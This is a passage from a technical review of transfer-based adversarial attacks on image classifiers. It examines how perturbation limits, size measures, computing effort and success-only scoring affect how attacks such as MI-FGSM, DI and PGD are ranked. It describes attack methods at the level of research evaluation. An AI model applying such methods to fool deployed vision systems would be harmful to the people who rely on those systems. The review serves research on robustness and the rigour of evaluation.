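| *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* | 2026 | 16 |

The entries for Wang, Liu and Chang and for Fenaux and colleagues are for ImageNet; on CIFAR-10 both used 8.

Several limits are in use, so a success rate means little unless the limit is given with it. Zheng and colleagues' untargeted MI-FGSM images fooled the 31 targets on average 30.1% of the time at a limit of 4 and 57.1% at 16. A new attack that scored 45% at 4 would do much better than MI-FGSM at the same limit, but would look worse if compared with the MI-FGSM result at 16.

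### What people see at these sizes

Attack papers often call their perturbations imperceptible. Dong and colleagues describe adversarial examples as adding "small, human-imperceptible noises", but their experiments measure only how often models fail. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* more cautiously describes perturbations with a budget of 8 as barely noticeable in some of its images and more apparent in others. The researchers relied on their own impression rather than a test with viewers, but their description is plausible because noise is easier to see in a clear sky than in fur or grass.

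Experiments with people have mostly tested whether a perturbation influences their answers, not whether they notice it. For *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues used an ensemble of classifiers to make altered images, with a limit of 32, and showed each one for less than a tenth of a second. Viewers then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on these images than on images with the same perturbation added upside down. Turning a perturbation upside down doesn't change its size, so the extra mistakes must have come from its pattern.

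In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested whether smaller changes affect people who have time to look carefully. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, whether or not the photograph contained one. More often than chance would predict, people chose the version altered to make a classifier label it a cat, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2.

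A limit of 16, or even 4, therefore doesn't guarantee that a perturbation has no effect on people. But the effect on people is far weaker than the effect on a classifier. Perturbations with a limit of 2 slightly shifted people's choices when they had to pick one of two pictures, while a white-box attack with the same limit made Inception v3 misclassify more than two-thirds of all images.

Neither experiment shows how often people would notice the changes a typical transfer attack makes to images at a limit of 16. To find out, researchers would have to ask viewers to tell altered photographs from unaltered ones. They would have to test each attack separately, because two attacks can produce quite different patterns under the same limit.

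## The argument for scoring by success alone

The 2022 version of the paper that introduced AB-FGSM explains that it scores attacks only by success rate because it studies transferability and is "not concerned with perturbation size".

A researcher could mean three different things by that:

- No limit applies, so any change to the picture counts as long as the model then gets it wrong.
- Every attack has the same limit, and the researcher doesn't report how much of it each attack used.
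- The researcher reports results at only one limit, so readers can't tell whether the ranking would hold at another.

All attacks in the main AB-FGSM tables have the same perturbation limit, 16 on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-10, but the tables don't show how much of that limit each attack used.

Those tables give only one limit for each collection of images, but in a separate experiment the researchers varied it from 0 to 40, with Inception v3 as the surrogate and Inception-ResNet v2 as the target. MI-FGSM transferred slightly better than AB-FGSM up to a limit of about 17, and AB-FGSM did better above that. The usual limit of 16 is therefore close to the point where the two best attacks change places. (In the main table, AB-FGSM leads MI-FGSM by 5.2 points on the same two models at 16. The experiments disagree, perhaps because other settings differed.)

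The researchers disregard perturbation size only when they score transfer. For attacks on the surrogate, they list it as a contribution that AB-FGSM needs the smallest perturbations to succeed every time. On Inception v3, AB-FGSM fooled the model on every image at a perturbation limit of 5, while the other four attacks succeeded on 94% to 98% of images.

### Attacks with no limit

A success rate means nothing if the attack can change the picture without limit, because the original label is correct only while the picture still shows the same thing. Suppose an attack replaces a photograph of a dog with random noise. Almost any classifier will give a label other than "dog", so the attack scores about 100% on the surrogate and on every target. But the classifiers haven't made a mistake, because the picture no longer shows a dog.

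*Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (Lindqvist, 2021) reports an experiment that ran PGD on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. The perturbation limit was 8, but Inception v3 works with pixel values from −1 to 1, so no value can change by more than 2 and the limit rules nothing out. It is equivalent to a limit of 1,020 on the 0 to 255 scale.

Lindqvist then repeated the attack with the limit converted to the right scale, 8/127.5, or about 0.063. The transfer rates count only images that had fooled Inception v3:

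| PGD limit, on a scale from −1 to 1 | Average L-infinity norm | Transfer rate to VGG19 | Transfer rate to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.99 | 100% | 100% |
| 8/127.5 | 0.06 | 19% | 14% |

The first run produced images of pure noise, but it would count as a perfect attack if scored by transfer rate alone. In the table, only the average perturbation size indicates that the images were noise.

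Another attack in the study, taken from a software library, erased pictures. The library squeezed pixel values into the range from 0 to 1, although VGG19 and ResNet-50 take inputs over a range 255 wide. The images made on those two models were mostly blank, and they fooled all three models every time. In the untargeted tests, every transfer rate above 42% came from an attack that had turned photographs into noise or erased much of them. Lindqvist concludes that transfer rate alone can be a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

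### The argument in four premises

With a shared limit, the case for counting only successes is much stronger. The AB-FGSM researchers don't spell it out, but a full version would need four premises:

1. The question is whether an attack fools a model that the attacker hasn't seen.
2. Every perturbation within the limit is equally acceptable.
3. All the attacks work under the same limit.
4. Making perturbations smaller is a different aim, and pursuing it reduces transfer.

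If all four hold, the attack that fools the unseen model most often is the best one, and perturbation size does not affect the ranking.

The first premise defines the subject of transfer research, and it is hard to dispute as a definition. An attacker who can't see inside the target gains nothing from a tiny perturbation that fails. Wrong labels are also easy to count, while researchers disagree about how to measure how noticeable a perturbation is. Carlini and Wagner write that no distance metric perfectly measures how similar two images look to people, and they leave the search for a good one to others.

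"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" reports experiments in which success rate alone can't distinguish the attacks. Its attacks search for the smallest perturbation that works, with no fixed limit, so an attack counts as successful however large the change. In untargeted tests on ImageNet, both the paper's L2 attack and an earlier one called DeepFool succeeded on every image, and only perturbation size distinguishes them. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the average L2 norm was 0.32 for the paper's attack and 0.91 for DeepFool. When perturbation size is capped at a fixed limit, success rates can distinguish the attacks instead.

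### The 2017 competition

The clearest example of success-only scoring is a competition that Google Brain ran for the 2017 NIPS conference, described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018). Some teams submitted attacks, and others submitted defences (classifiers built to resist attacks). The attackers couldn't see or query the defences, so they had to rely on transfer.

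The organisers collected 5,000 new photographs, kept them secret until the final round and divided them into batches of 100. For each batch they drew a limit at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 and gave it to every attack. They then clipped the altered images to that limit themselves and ran every defence on the results. An untargeted attack earned one point each time a defence gave an altered image a wrong label, and its final score was the share of possible points it earned:

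$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{number of defences} \times \text{number of photographs}}$$

The formula has no term for size, so perturbations of 3 and 16 score the same if both are within the limit and fool the defence.

The organisers decided in advance which perturbations they would accept, and every team could plan around the limit. This is good support for treating all perturbations within the limit as equally acceptable. In the targeted contest, for example, the winners, Dong and colleagues, attacked an ensemble of two models when the limit was below 8 and an ensemble of five otherwise. It would be unfair to deduct points afterwards from a team for using the whole limit.

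However, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) write in *CAAD 2018* that the rules limited perturbation size to keep the distortions visually imperceptible. A change of 4 has no advantage with viewers if nobody can see a change of 16, but if some viewers notice 16 and miss 4, the two are equal only under the rules. There is little evidence that people generally miss changes of 16, so treating the two as equal is easier to defend as a contest rule than as a claim about perception.

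The competition is also a good model for holding attacks to a shared limit. Every attack had the same photographs and the same limit for each batch, and clipping enforced that limit even if a team's code didn't. Papers don't always have such a check, so limits can look the same when they aren't. In Lindqvist's study, PGD also ran on ResNet-50 with a limit of 8, but on a scale 255 wide, which was not the scale used for Inception v3. Those images transferred to Inception v3 36% of the time and to VGG19 42% of the time. A reader who compared these rates with the 100% from Inception v3, without noticing the difference in scale, would conclude that Inception v3 was by far the better surrogate.

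Organisers who score attacks by success alone still have to decide how to combine the successes. Among the 91 untargeted attacks in the final round of one competition, the winner earned 410,363 of a possible 525,000 points, or 78.2%, and the runner-up earned 77.7%. FGSM, the organisers' baseline, scored 34.6%. The organisers also calculated each attack's success against the defence that resisted it best, where the winner scored 13.6% and the runner-up 34.1%. Both measures ignore perturbation size, but they rank the two attacks differently. An attacker who expects a strong defence might well prefer the runner-up.

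The published score also pools the four limits, so a team that did unusually well at 16 and poorly at 4 could tie with a team that did the reverse. Pooling them is better than testing at 16 alone, since an attack can't win by suiting one limit, but separate scores for each limit would have been more informative.

### Doubling the perturbation

Contestants had good reason to use the whole perturbation limit. The CAAD competition of 2018 had nearly the same rules as the 2017 competition, but it fixed the limit at 32 and allowed about one second of computing time per image instead of five. Sharma, Le and Alzantot first entered the 2017 winners' attack with 7 steps instead of 10 to save time, and it came seventh in a development round.

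Sharma and colleagues switched to a neural network that had learned to produce perturbations with a limit of 16, and doubled each finished perturbation to use the new, higher limit. They explain that an untargeted attack does better with larger perturbations, whereas a targeted attack has to shape them more carefully. They won both attack contests that year, using this method for the untargeted one.

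In their tests, the doubled perturbations fooled the defence that had won in 2017 on 100% of images, compared with 69.9% for the shortened MI-FGSM attack. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of doubling, because the network differs from MI-FGSM in other ways. But they still considered doubling worth doing, even though it uses no new information about any model.

If every attack uses the full perturbation limit, the L-infinity norms are all the same, so there is no need to report them. Success rates then compare the attacks fairly in that respect, although perturbations with the same largest change can still differ in other ways. But a contest scored by success alone never rewards a team for finding a smaller perturbation that works just as well, so it can't show whether one exists.

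The change in the winning method is also a reason to be cautious about results at a single limit. MI-FGSM won at limits of 4 to 16 and came seventh at 32. The shorter computing time and a year of progress by other teams probably explain part of the drop, so the larger limit may not have changed the order by itself.

### Whether attackers need to hide the change

Much of the interest in small perturbations comes from the idea that an attacker has to avoid being noticed. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a changed input that people couldn't tell from the original, but they didn't find a compelling example.

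They did find many attackers with looser requirements. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. Viewers know the stream is pirated and will put up with odd cropping or a large border as long as they can watch the fight. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, since nobody will compare it with an original. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with face recognition can show the camera anything.

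Gilmer and colleagues arrange such cases by what the attacker may submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so that people can't tell | No compelling example found |
| A given input, with its content preserved | Pirated boxing match |
| Anything that looks or sounds like a normal input | A disguise that gets past both a face-recognition camera and the guards |
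| Anything that carries the required content | Spam, malware |
| Anything | Stolen phone |

For the pirate, a perturbation of 16 is no worse than one of 4, and the argument for scoring by success alone depends on this. The table also explains why the noise image fails, without using a norm. Noise doesn't preserve the content that people would pay to watch.

But the same examples also weaken the case for the limit. A pirate who crops the video or films a television screen changes many pixel values by far more than 16. The attack that performs best under a limit of 16 may be a poor choice for someone who isn't bound by it, so the pirate can't use the success rates in transfer papers to choose an attack.

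Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that a norm measures what people see. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most photographs it produces a large perturbation in any of the usual norms. Two altered images can be equally far from the original in the L2 norm while one looks almost untouched and the other badly damaged. A norm limit therefore excludes some changes that viewers would accept and allows some that they would notice.

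They also don't claim that visibility never matters. In many of their examples, an attacker would benefit from a less noticeable change, because it is easier to deny or because the attack works for longer before someone detects it. If two attacks had the same success rate, an attacker would presumably choose the less noticeable one, but both would get the same score under success-only scoring.

Gilmer and colleagues also make a more basic objection to the first premise, that fooling the model may not be what the attacker needs. A popular example in this research is a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Someone who wants to cause a crash could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and doesn't depend on transfer. Designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues were writing about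 papers on defences, but the point applies to attacks too. A high transfer rate shows that two models share a weakness, but not whether anyone would exploit it.

A shared limit on perturbation size can still be useful in an experiment. It keeps the content recognisable in most photographs and lets researchers compare attacks on equal terms. That is enough to study why models share errors, but not to establish how dangerous an attack is.

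### Why the smallest perturbation transfers badly

The fourth premise has the most direct evidence. The AB-FGSM paper left attacks that minimise the perturbation out of its comparison because earlier work had found that they transfer poorly. They do so because they stop at roughly the smallest change that fools the source model, which is often too small to fool another model.

A minimum-distance attack looks for the nearest image that the surrogate gets wrong:

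$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x') \neq y$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two images, such as the L2 norm of the perturbation. A maximum-confidence attack starts with a limit $d_{\max}$ and makes the surrogate as wrong as possible inside it:

$$\max_{x'} \; \Big[\max_{l \neq y} Z_l(x') - Z_y(x')\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le d_{\max}$$

Here $Z_l$ is the surrogate's logit, or raw score, for label $l$. The expression in brackets is the lead of the highest-scoring wrong label over the true one. The minimum-distance attack stops as soon as this lead is above zero, at the decision boundary where the surrogate's label changes. The maximum-confidence attack keeps increasing the lead as far as the limit allows.

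The target's boundary is usually somewhere else. Suppose the surrogate's label changes once the image has moved 3 units, measured by the L2 norm, along the surrogate's gradient. The target is just as easy to fool, with a boundary 3 units away along its own gradient, but the alignment between the two gradients, $\cos\theta$, is 0.5. In the straight-line approximation that Demontis and colleagues use, the attack then has to travel $1/\cos\theta$ times as far, or

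$$\frac{3}{0.5} = 6 \text{ units}$$

to fool the target. A minimum-distance attack stops just past 3 and fails. A maximum-confidence attack with a limit of 8 goes the full distance and fools both models. When the two boundaries are equally far away in this sense, a minimum-distance attack fails on the target at any alignment below 1. Real boundaries curve, so this is only a rough picture, but it explains why a perturbation can be perfectly adequate for the surrogate and too short for nearly everything else.

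Carlini and Wagner built a control for this into their attack, the confidence parameter κ. The attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a multiple of

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $t$ is the label the attacker wants. Suppose the score for $t$ is 12 and the next highest score is 9, a lead of 3. With κ = 0, $f$ can't go below zero, so the lead of 3 earns nothing. The attack can shrink the perturbation until the lead has almost gone. With κ = 20, $f$ keeps falling until the lead reaches 20, and the attack accepts a larger perturbation to get there.

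One test of the effect used handwritten digits and two models, each trained on half of the training data. The share of images that transferred rose linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then stayed near 100%. A repeat of the test used a target trained by defensive distillation, in which a network learns from another network's probabilities in order to resist attacks. Transfer to that target also reached 100%, but only at κ = 40.

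Results on ImageNet are much weaker. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 classifiers, reports that raising κ improved transfer only slightly and made the attack fail more often on the surrogate. I-FGSM transferred much better, although the two attacks did not share a perturbation limit. When Lindqvist raised κ from 0 to 100 on Inception v3, the largest change to any pixel value rose on average from about 3 to about 34 on the 0 to 255 scale, while transfer rose from 17% to 22% on VGG19 and from 12% to 17% on ResNet-50. Some of the errors counted as transfer may also have occurred on the original photographs.

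In the same study, PGD with a limit of 8 had transfer rates of 19% and 14%, only 3 points lower on each target than Carlini and Wagner's attack. The comparison is a little unfair to Carlini and Wagner's attack, which tries to keep the L2 norm small rather than the largest change. Still, its much larger perturbation brought very little extra transfer. Moving an image further past the surrogate's boundary helps only to the extent that it also moves the image closer to the target's boundary.

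*TREND* (2020) reports the same trade-off more directly. PGD transferred better than DeepFool or Carlini and Wagner's attack at κ = 0. Raising κ to 30 improved transfer and increased the L2 and L-infinity norms. The paper advises against DeepFool for transfer attacks, since raising the confidence with which its images are misclassified would defeat its purpose of finding the smallest change.

### Two aims, and what they imply for scoring

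In *Wild Patterns*, a history of research on attacks against machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) call it a misconception that adversarial examples should have the smallest possible perturbation. They trace it to Szegedy and colleagues, who were trying to understand what networks learn and were surprised by how small a change could alter a label. The smallest change is the right thing to measure when studying how sensitive a model is, but a security test is meant to show what an attacker could do. An attacker who may change an image by 16 has no reason to stop at 3 and risk failure.

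The best defence of the AB-FGSM paper's decision to score by success alone is that the paper studied attacks meant for unseen models. An attack that minimised its perturbation would have been designed for a different goal, and penalising the others for larger perturbations would have rewarded the wrong behaviour.

Biggio and Roli recommend increasing the limit on perturbation size in steps and plotting the results, which they call a security evaluation curve, rather than reporting a single success rate. One classifier may hold up better than another against small perturbations and worse against large ones, and researchers can't see this from a test at one limit. Their view supports ignoring how small an attack could have made its perturbation, but it counts against reporting results at only one limit.

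The evidence on κ also reveals a tension in the argument. If larger perturbations improve transfer, a higher transfer rate may mean only that an attack used more of the perturbation limit. On the two digit models, for example, a researcher who entered Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ = 0 and again with κ = 20 would see the second entry transfer far better. Judged by success rates alone, the second entry would look like a better method, although it is the same attack with a different stopping point.

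A shared limit on perturbation size reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because an attack that stops below the limit still gets the same credit for each model it fools as an attack that uses the whole limit.

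## What attacks with the same limit can still differ in

An L-infinity limit doesn't restrict how many pixel values an attack changes, what pattern the changes form or how much computation the attack uses. If any of these affects transfer or how the picture looks, attacks with the same limit aren't on equal terms, although the argument for scoring by success alone assumes they are.

### How much room the limit leaves

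A 299 by 299 colour photograph has 268,203 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, an attack that moves every one of them by the full limit of 16/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of

$$\frac{16}{255}\sqrt{268{,}203} \approx 32.5$$

If the attack moves only a quarter of the values by that amount and leaves the rest alone, the L2 norm is

$$\frac{16}{255}\sqrt{\frac{268{,}203}{4}} \approx 16.2$$

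Both perturbations meet the limit. So does a change of 16/255 to a single value, which has an L2 norm of only 0.063.

The L2 norm grows with the size of the picture, so studies are easier to compare by the root-mean-square (RMS) change, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values. On the 0 to 255 scale, the RMS change is 16 if every value moves by 16 and 8 if only a quarter of them do, whatever the size of the picture.

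FGSM moves nearly every value by the whole limit. I-FGSM often moves values much less, because its steps can cancel. With ten steps of 1.6, a value that goes up seven times and down three times ends only 6.4 above where it started. If each step's direction were a coin toss, the RMS change would be about 1.6 × √10, or 5.1. Momentum makes successive steps go in the same direction more often, so more values end up near the limit.

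### Comparing attacks at the same L2 size

Adding momentum changes both the direction of a perturbation and its size. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, both attacks had a limit of 16 and ran for ten steps. Images made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 in 36.5% of cases with I-FGSM and 57.9% with MI-FGSM. We can't tell from the success rates how much of the 21-point gain came from a larger perturbation.

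*Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reports that with a limit of 16, PGD typically produces an RMS change of about 7, while its versions with momentum and Nesterov momentum (the basis of NI-FGSM) produce about 12. FGSM's perturbations have an L2 norm about 130% larger than PGD's, which is the maximum the limit allows.

The main experiments started with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and excluded those that the surrogate misclassified before the attack. There were four surrogates and nine targets, three of them adversarially trained. The seven attacks differed only in the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. One used plain gradient descent, two used momentum or Nesterov momentum, and three used optimisers from the Adam family. The seventh used M-SVAG, which adjusts momentum steps for the variability of the gradient.

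Chen and colleagues first stopped each attack when the surrogate's loss reached a set value, so that every attack did about the same damage to the surrogate. The attacks in the Adam family made the largest perturbations and transferred best. The two momentum attacks made the smallest and transferred worst, although momentum usually improves transfer. Momentum probably raised the surrogate's loss so quickly that these attacks stopped before their perturbations had grown. Larger perturbations didn't always transfer better, since gradient descent made larger ones than M-SVAG but transferred slightly less well.

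A correlation like this could have another cause, so the researchers also changed the size directly. They added a reward for size to the loss:

$$J' = J(x', y) + \gamma\,\|x' - x\|_2$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much the size counts. They again stopped each attack at the same value of the original loss, $J$. The perturbations were larger, and transfer improved for every attack on every surrogate.

Finally, they stopped each attack when its RMS change reached 15. For any given surrogate, almost all the attacks then had about the same average success rate on the nine targets, although the choice of optimiser had made a clear difference when perturbation sizes varied.

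One of the seven optimisers was AdaBelief, so AB-FGSM's lead over MI-FGSM may come partly from larger perturbations.

The matched comparison does have a weakness. An RMS change of 15 is close to the maximum of 16. To reach it by moving some values by 16 and leaving the others alone, an attack would have to move

$$\left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^2 \approx 88\%$$

of them. At that point, the attacks can differ in little except whether each value goes up or down. Differences that exist at more typical sizes might disappear, so a comparison at an RMS change of 10 would be more convincing.

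Chen and colleagues show that most of the gaps between the optimisers shrink when the perturbations are equally large. This qualifies the rankings of attacks such as I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and AB-FGSM but doesn't reverse them.

### When size doesn't explain transfer

Many newer attacks change more than the optimiser. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, compared PGD with 23 transfer attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using a limit of 16. They measured the size of each perturbation by its peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. If $r$ is the RMS change on the 0 to 255 scale,

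$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{r}$$

so a higher PSNR means a smaller perturbation. An attack that moved every value by 16 would score 24.0 decibels. PGD scored 28.1, which corresponds to an RMS change of about 10. That is larger than the 7 that Chen and colleagues give for PGD, presumably because the step settings differed.

The table below gives an approximate RMS change for six attacks, calculated from their average PSNR. It also gives the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical pictures. The last two columns show the percentage of images made on ResNet-50 that fooled each target. Both targets classified all the originals correctly.

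| Attack | RMS change | SSIM | VGG-19 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.0 | 0.714 | 72.7 | 43.6 |
| DI | 10.2 | 0.713 | 99.1 | 69.8 |
| AA | 11.9 | 0.665 | 64.1 | 43.5 |
| MI | 14.6 | 0.576 | 78.1 | 55.8 |
| RFA | 15.1 | 0.751 | 68.7 | 81.1 |
| CDA | 15.7 | 0.605 | 99.2 | 97.8 |

DI randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. Its perturbations are barely larger than PGD's, but its success rate against VGG-19 is 26 points higher. MI, the momentum attack, makes perturbations nearly 50% larger than PGD's, but its success rate is only 5 points higher. AA, which is designed to make an image's internal features in the surrogate resemble those of another category, uses larger perturbations than PGD but fools VGG-19 less often.

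DI's advantage over MI also holds at a limit of 8, where PGD fools VGG-19 on 50.7% of images, MI on 59.9% and DI on 92.6%. Perturbation size therefore explains much of the difference between optimisers, but it can't explain DI's advantage, so DI must be finding changes that suit other models better.

The results for FGSM are further evidence that perturbation size isn't all that matters. Its perturbations are the largest the limit allows, yet in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues it fooled VGG-16 on 54.6% of images, slightly fewer than MI-FGSM did. GRA, another gradient-based attack, reached 84.6%.

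### How the altered pictures look

Zhao and colleagues used three more measures of visibility. The first is a standard formula for colour difference, designed to match human vision. The second, LPIPS, compares the features that a neural network extracts from the original image and the altered one. The third, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the features of a batch of altered images with those of the originals.

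By these measures, nearly all the transfer attacks changed pictures more noticeably than PGD, even though the limit was the same. For example, LPIPS, which rises with the difference between two pictures, was 0.175 for PGD, 0.290 for MI and 0.337 for CDA. DI scored 0.176, almost the same as PGD, so better transfer doesn't always make the change more visible by this measure.

An attack's visibility can rank very differently depending on the measure. RFA, which uses an adversarially trained surrogate, has the second-largest RMS change of all the attacks but the best SSIM. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its perturbations are smooth and leave the structure of the picture largely intact.

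They also altered ten photographs with PGD and the 23 other attacks, arranged the results in 3,000 pairs, and asked ten graduate students which picture in each pair had better visual quality, or whether the two were similar. The students rated the pictures from generative attacks worst. These attacks, which include CDA, train a neural network to produce perturbations and have some of the highest transfer rates in the study.

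The study shows that people can see differences between attacks under a limit of 16. This undermines the idea that every perturbation within the limit is equally acceptable, at least when the limit is meant to keep changes hard to see. How often ordinary viewers would notice that something was wrong remains unknown, because the students already knew about adversarial examples and compared altered pictures with each other.

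A classifier can also often tell the attacks apart. Zhao and colleagues trained one to identify which of the 24 attacks had produced an altered image, and it was right 60.4% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. It was always right about generative attacks, which gives anyone who wants to conceal their method another reason to avoid them.

These findings do not change the ranking of the attacks by success, but some of the attacks near the top are also the easiest to see and identify.

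### Unequal computing effort

The amount of computing an attack uses can also affect its ranking, and here Zhao and colleagues found an order that needed reversing. They compared five attacks that alter the picture before computing a gradient:

- DI, from 2019, resizes and pads it.
- TI, also from 2019, shifts it.
- SI, from 2020, scales its pixel values.
- VT, from 2021, adds random noise.
- Admix, from 2021, mixes in part of a picture from another category.

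An attack can transform several copies of the picture at each step and average their gradients. More copies improve transfer, but each one needs its own gradient calculation. Papers on the later attacks often compared their own attack using several copies with DI using only one.

With Inception v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, DI succeeded on 76.46% of images when Zhao and colleagues gave it 20 copies, compared with 68.62% for VT with the same number. With only one copy, DI succeeded on 65.38%, less than VT with 20. The extra copies raised DI's success rate by 11 points, more than three times VT's lead over one-copy DI.

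With five copies each and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DI also had the highest success rate of the five attacks on four undefended targets. It led VT by only 1 point on ViT, a vision transformer, and VT did better against some defences, such as the purifier DiffPure (19.1% to DI's 16.1%). The results still contradict the claim that each later method improved on DI.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that DI transfers best because it varies the picture most. They measured how much each method changed the surrogate's score for its top label. DI changed it by 0.23 on average, more than 100 times as much as TI, which was next at 0.0017. Their explanation fits the success of DI and TI but not the whole ranking, since VT varies the picture less than SI but transfers better.

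The number of steps can also favour one kind of attack. MI and closely related attacks reached their best transfer within about 10 steps, and more steps sometimes made it worse. Zhao and colleagues gave most of the other iterative attacks 50 steps to make sure they had finished improving. A test that gives every attack 10 steps therefore stops some of them before they have finished improving.

### General damage or a shared weakness

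Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that an untargeted attack with a limit of 16 may simply damage the picture, for instance by hiding the details that distinguish two breeds of dog. They therefore object to treating its transfer as evidence that two models share a weakness, as researchers often do.

They used a smaller limit and targeted attacks to test this. Damage should matter less at a limit of 4, the limit that RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, uses for ImageNet, as Fenaux and colleagues note. In a targeted attack, general damage is unlikely to produce the one label that the attacker chose. These are the average success rates on three undefended models, in per cent, for images made on ResNet-50:

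| Attack | Untargeted, limit 16 | Untargeted, limit 4 | Targeted, limit 16 | Targeted, limit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FAP | 17.1 | 5.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| P2FA | 30.2 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| MEF | 49.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| AWT | 50.2 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BFA | 51.4 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| OPS | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 0.3 |

A shared weakness could also produce the large drop at a limit of 4. When the gradients of two models are only partly aligned, a transferred perturbation has to be larger than a white-box one to have the same effect, so many images would stop fooling the target model at a smaller limit.

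The targeted results are more informative, and for OPS they are evidence against the objection. If damage spread errors evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the chosen label would come up about once in 1,000 tries. OPS produced it in 176 of 1,500 tries, including 101 of the 500 on ConvNeXt-B. Damage alone is very unlikely to produce the chosen label that often, so OPS must have found something that the models have in common.

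For the other attacks, low targeted success doesn't prove that their untargeted success was only damage. Targeted transfer is much harder, and the attacks had few steps to achieve it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues list 10 steps for targeted attacks on classifiers, whereas Wang, Ge and colleagues allow 300. Some attacks often failed even on the surrogate. BFA produced the chosen label on ResNet-50 for only 27.0% of images, so its 0.6% success rate on the other models is partly a failure of optimisation.

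PGD's low untargeted score also shows that an attack with a limit of 16 doesn't necessarily do much damage. However, PGD tends to use less of the limit than many transfer attacks do, so damage could still explain their success.

A more direct test would keep the size of each perturbation but destroy its relation to the picture, for example by turning the perturbation upside down, as Elsayed and colleagues did in their experiment with human viewers. Damage would explain most of the 71.9% if the altered OPS perturbations still fooled the models nearly as often, and very little if their success fell close to zero. Wang, Zheng and colleagues don't report this kind of control or one with random noise.

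CDA also gives the objection some support. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, its images fooled DenseNet-121 99.2% of the time at a limit of 16, compared with 79.6% for PGD. At a limit of 8, PGD did better, with 53.9% to CDA's 45.4%. CDA adds much the same pattern to every photograph, and almost all its images at a limit of 16 were labelled "harp", so the classifier seems to have responded more to the pattern than to the photograph. This differs somewhat from general damage to the image, which would presumably produce a variety of labels, but it isn't a subtle weakness in how models classify a particular picture either.

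The controls in the table change only the middle of the ranking. OPS is first and PGD is last or tied for last in every column. When the untargeted limit drops to 4, BFA falls from second to fourth and MEF rises from fourth to second, but the gaps between them are small in both columns.

OPS's lead over PGD against four adversarially trained models almost disappears when the limit is lowered from 16 to 4. Average transfer success falls from 48.5% to 5.9% for OPS and from 37.2% to 5.8% for PGD. The controls therefore affect the meaning of a high score at 16 and the size of an attack's lead more than they affect the ranking.

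### The medical imaging study

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* found a correlation of only 0.03 between success and L2 norm across 3,500 combinations of image collection, perturbation limit, surrogate, target and attack. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. This result seems to contradict the evidence that perturbation size matters. Zhang and Li (2018), in their survey *Adversarial Examples*, give the usual expectation that transfer rises with perturbation size within a certain range.

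The study tested four convolutional networks and three vision transformers with seven attacks and five limits from 2 to 32. It used chest X-rays and pictures of skin, tissue and retinas. The researchers ran all seven models with their ImageNet weights and did not fine-tune them on medical pictures.

This is a serious problem for the success rates. ImageNet's categories are mostly everyday objects and animals, not skin lesions or retinal diseases, and a model can't learn to name a disease without training on examples of it. If its final layer is replaced with an untrained one that has the right number of outputs, its answers will be close to guesses. Guesses spread evenly over the categories would be wrong 80% of the time on the retina collection (five categories), 86% on the skin collection (seven) and 89% on the tissue collection (nine).

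*Beyond Attack Success Rate* counts every altered image that a model gets wrong, including those the model already got wrong before they were altered. The paper doesn't report accuracy on unaltered images, so readers can't subtract those errors.

Ordinary errors could easily make the results look flat. Let $e$ be a model's error rate on unaltered images and $a$ the share of its correct answers that the attack turns into errors. If the images it already misread stay wrong, the reported rate is

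$$e + (1-e)\,a$$

If $e$ is 75%, the convolutional networks' black-box range of 75.5% to 79.0% would correspond to values of $a$ from 2% to 16%. The attack would have become eight times as effective on the pictures that the models could classify, while the reported rate rose by only 3.5 percentage points.

The 75% is an assumption, but several other results suggest that ordinary errors were common. All the attacks except an ensemble attack had average black-box success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. FGSM and attacks designed for transfer normally differ by far more than that. The scores would be this close if most of the errors had nothing to do with the attack.

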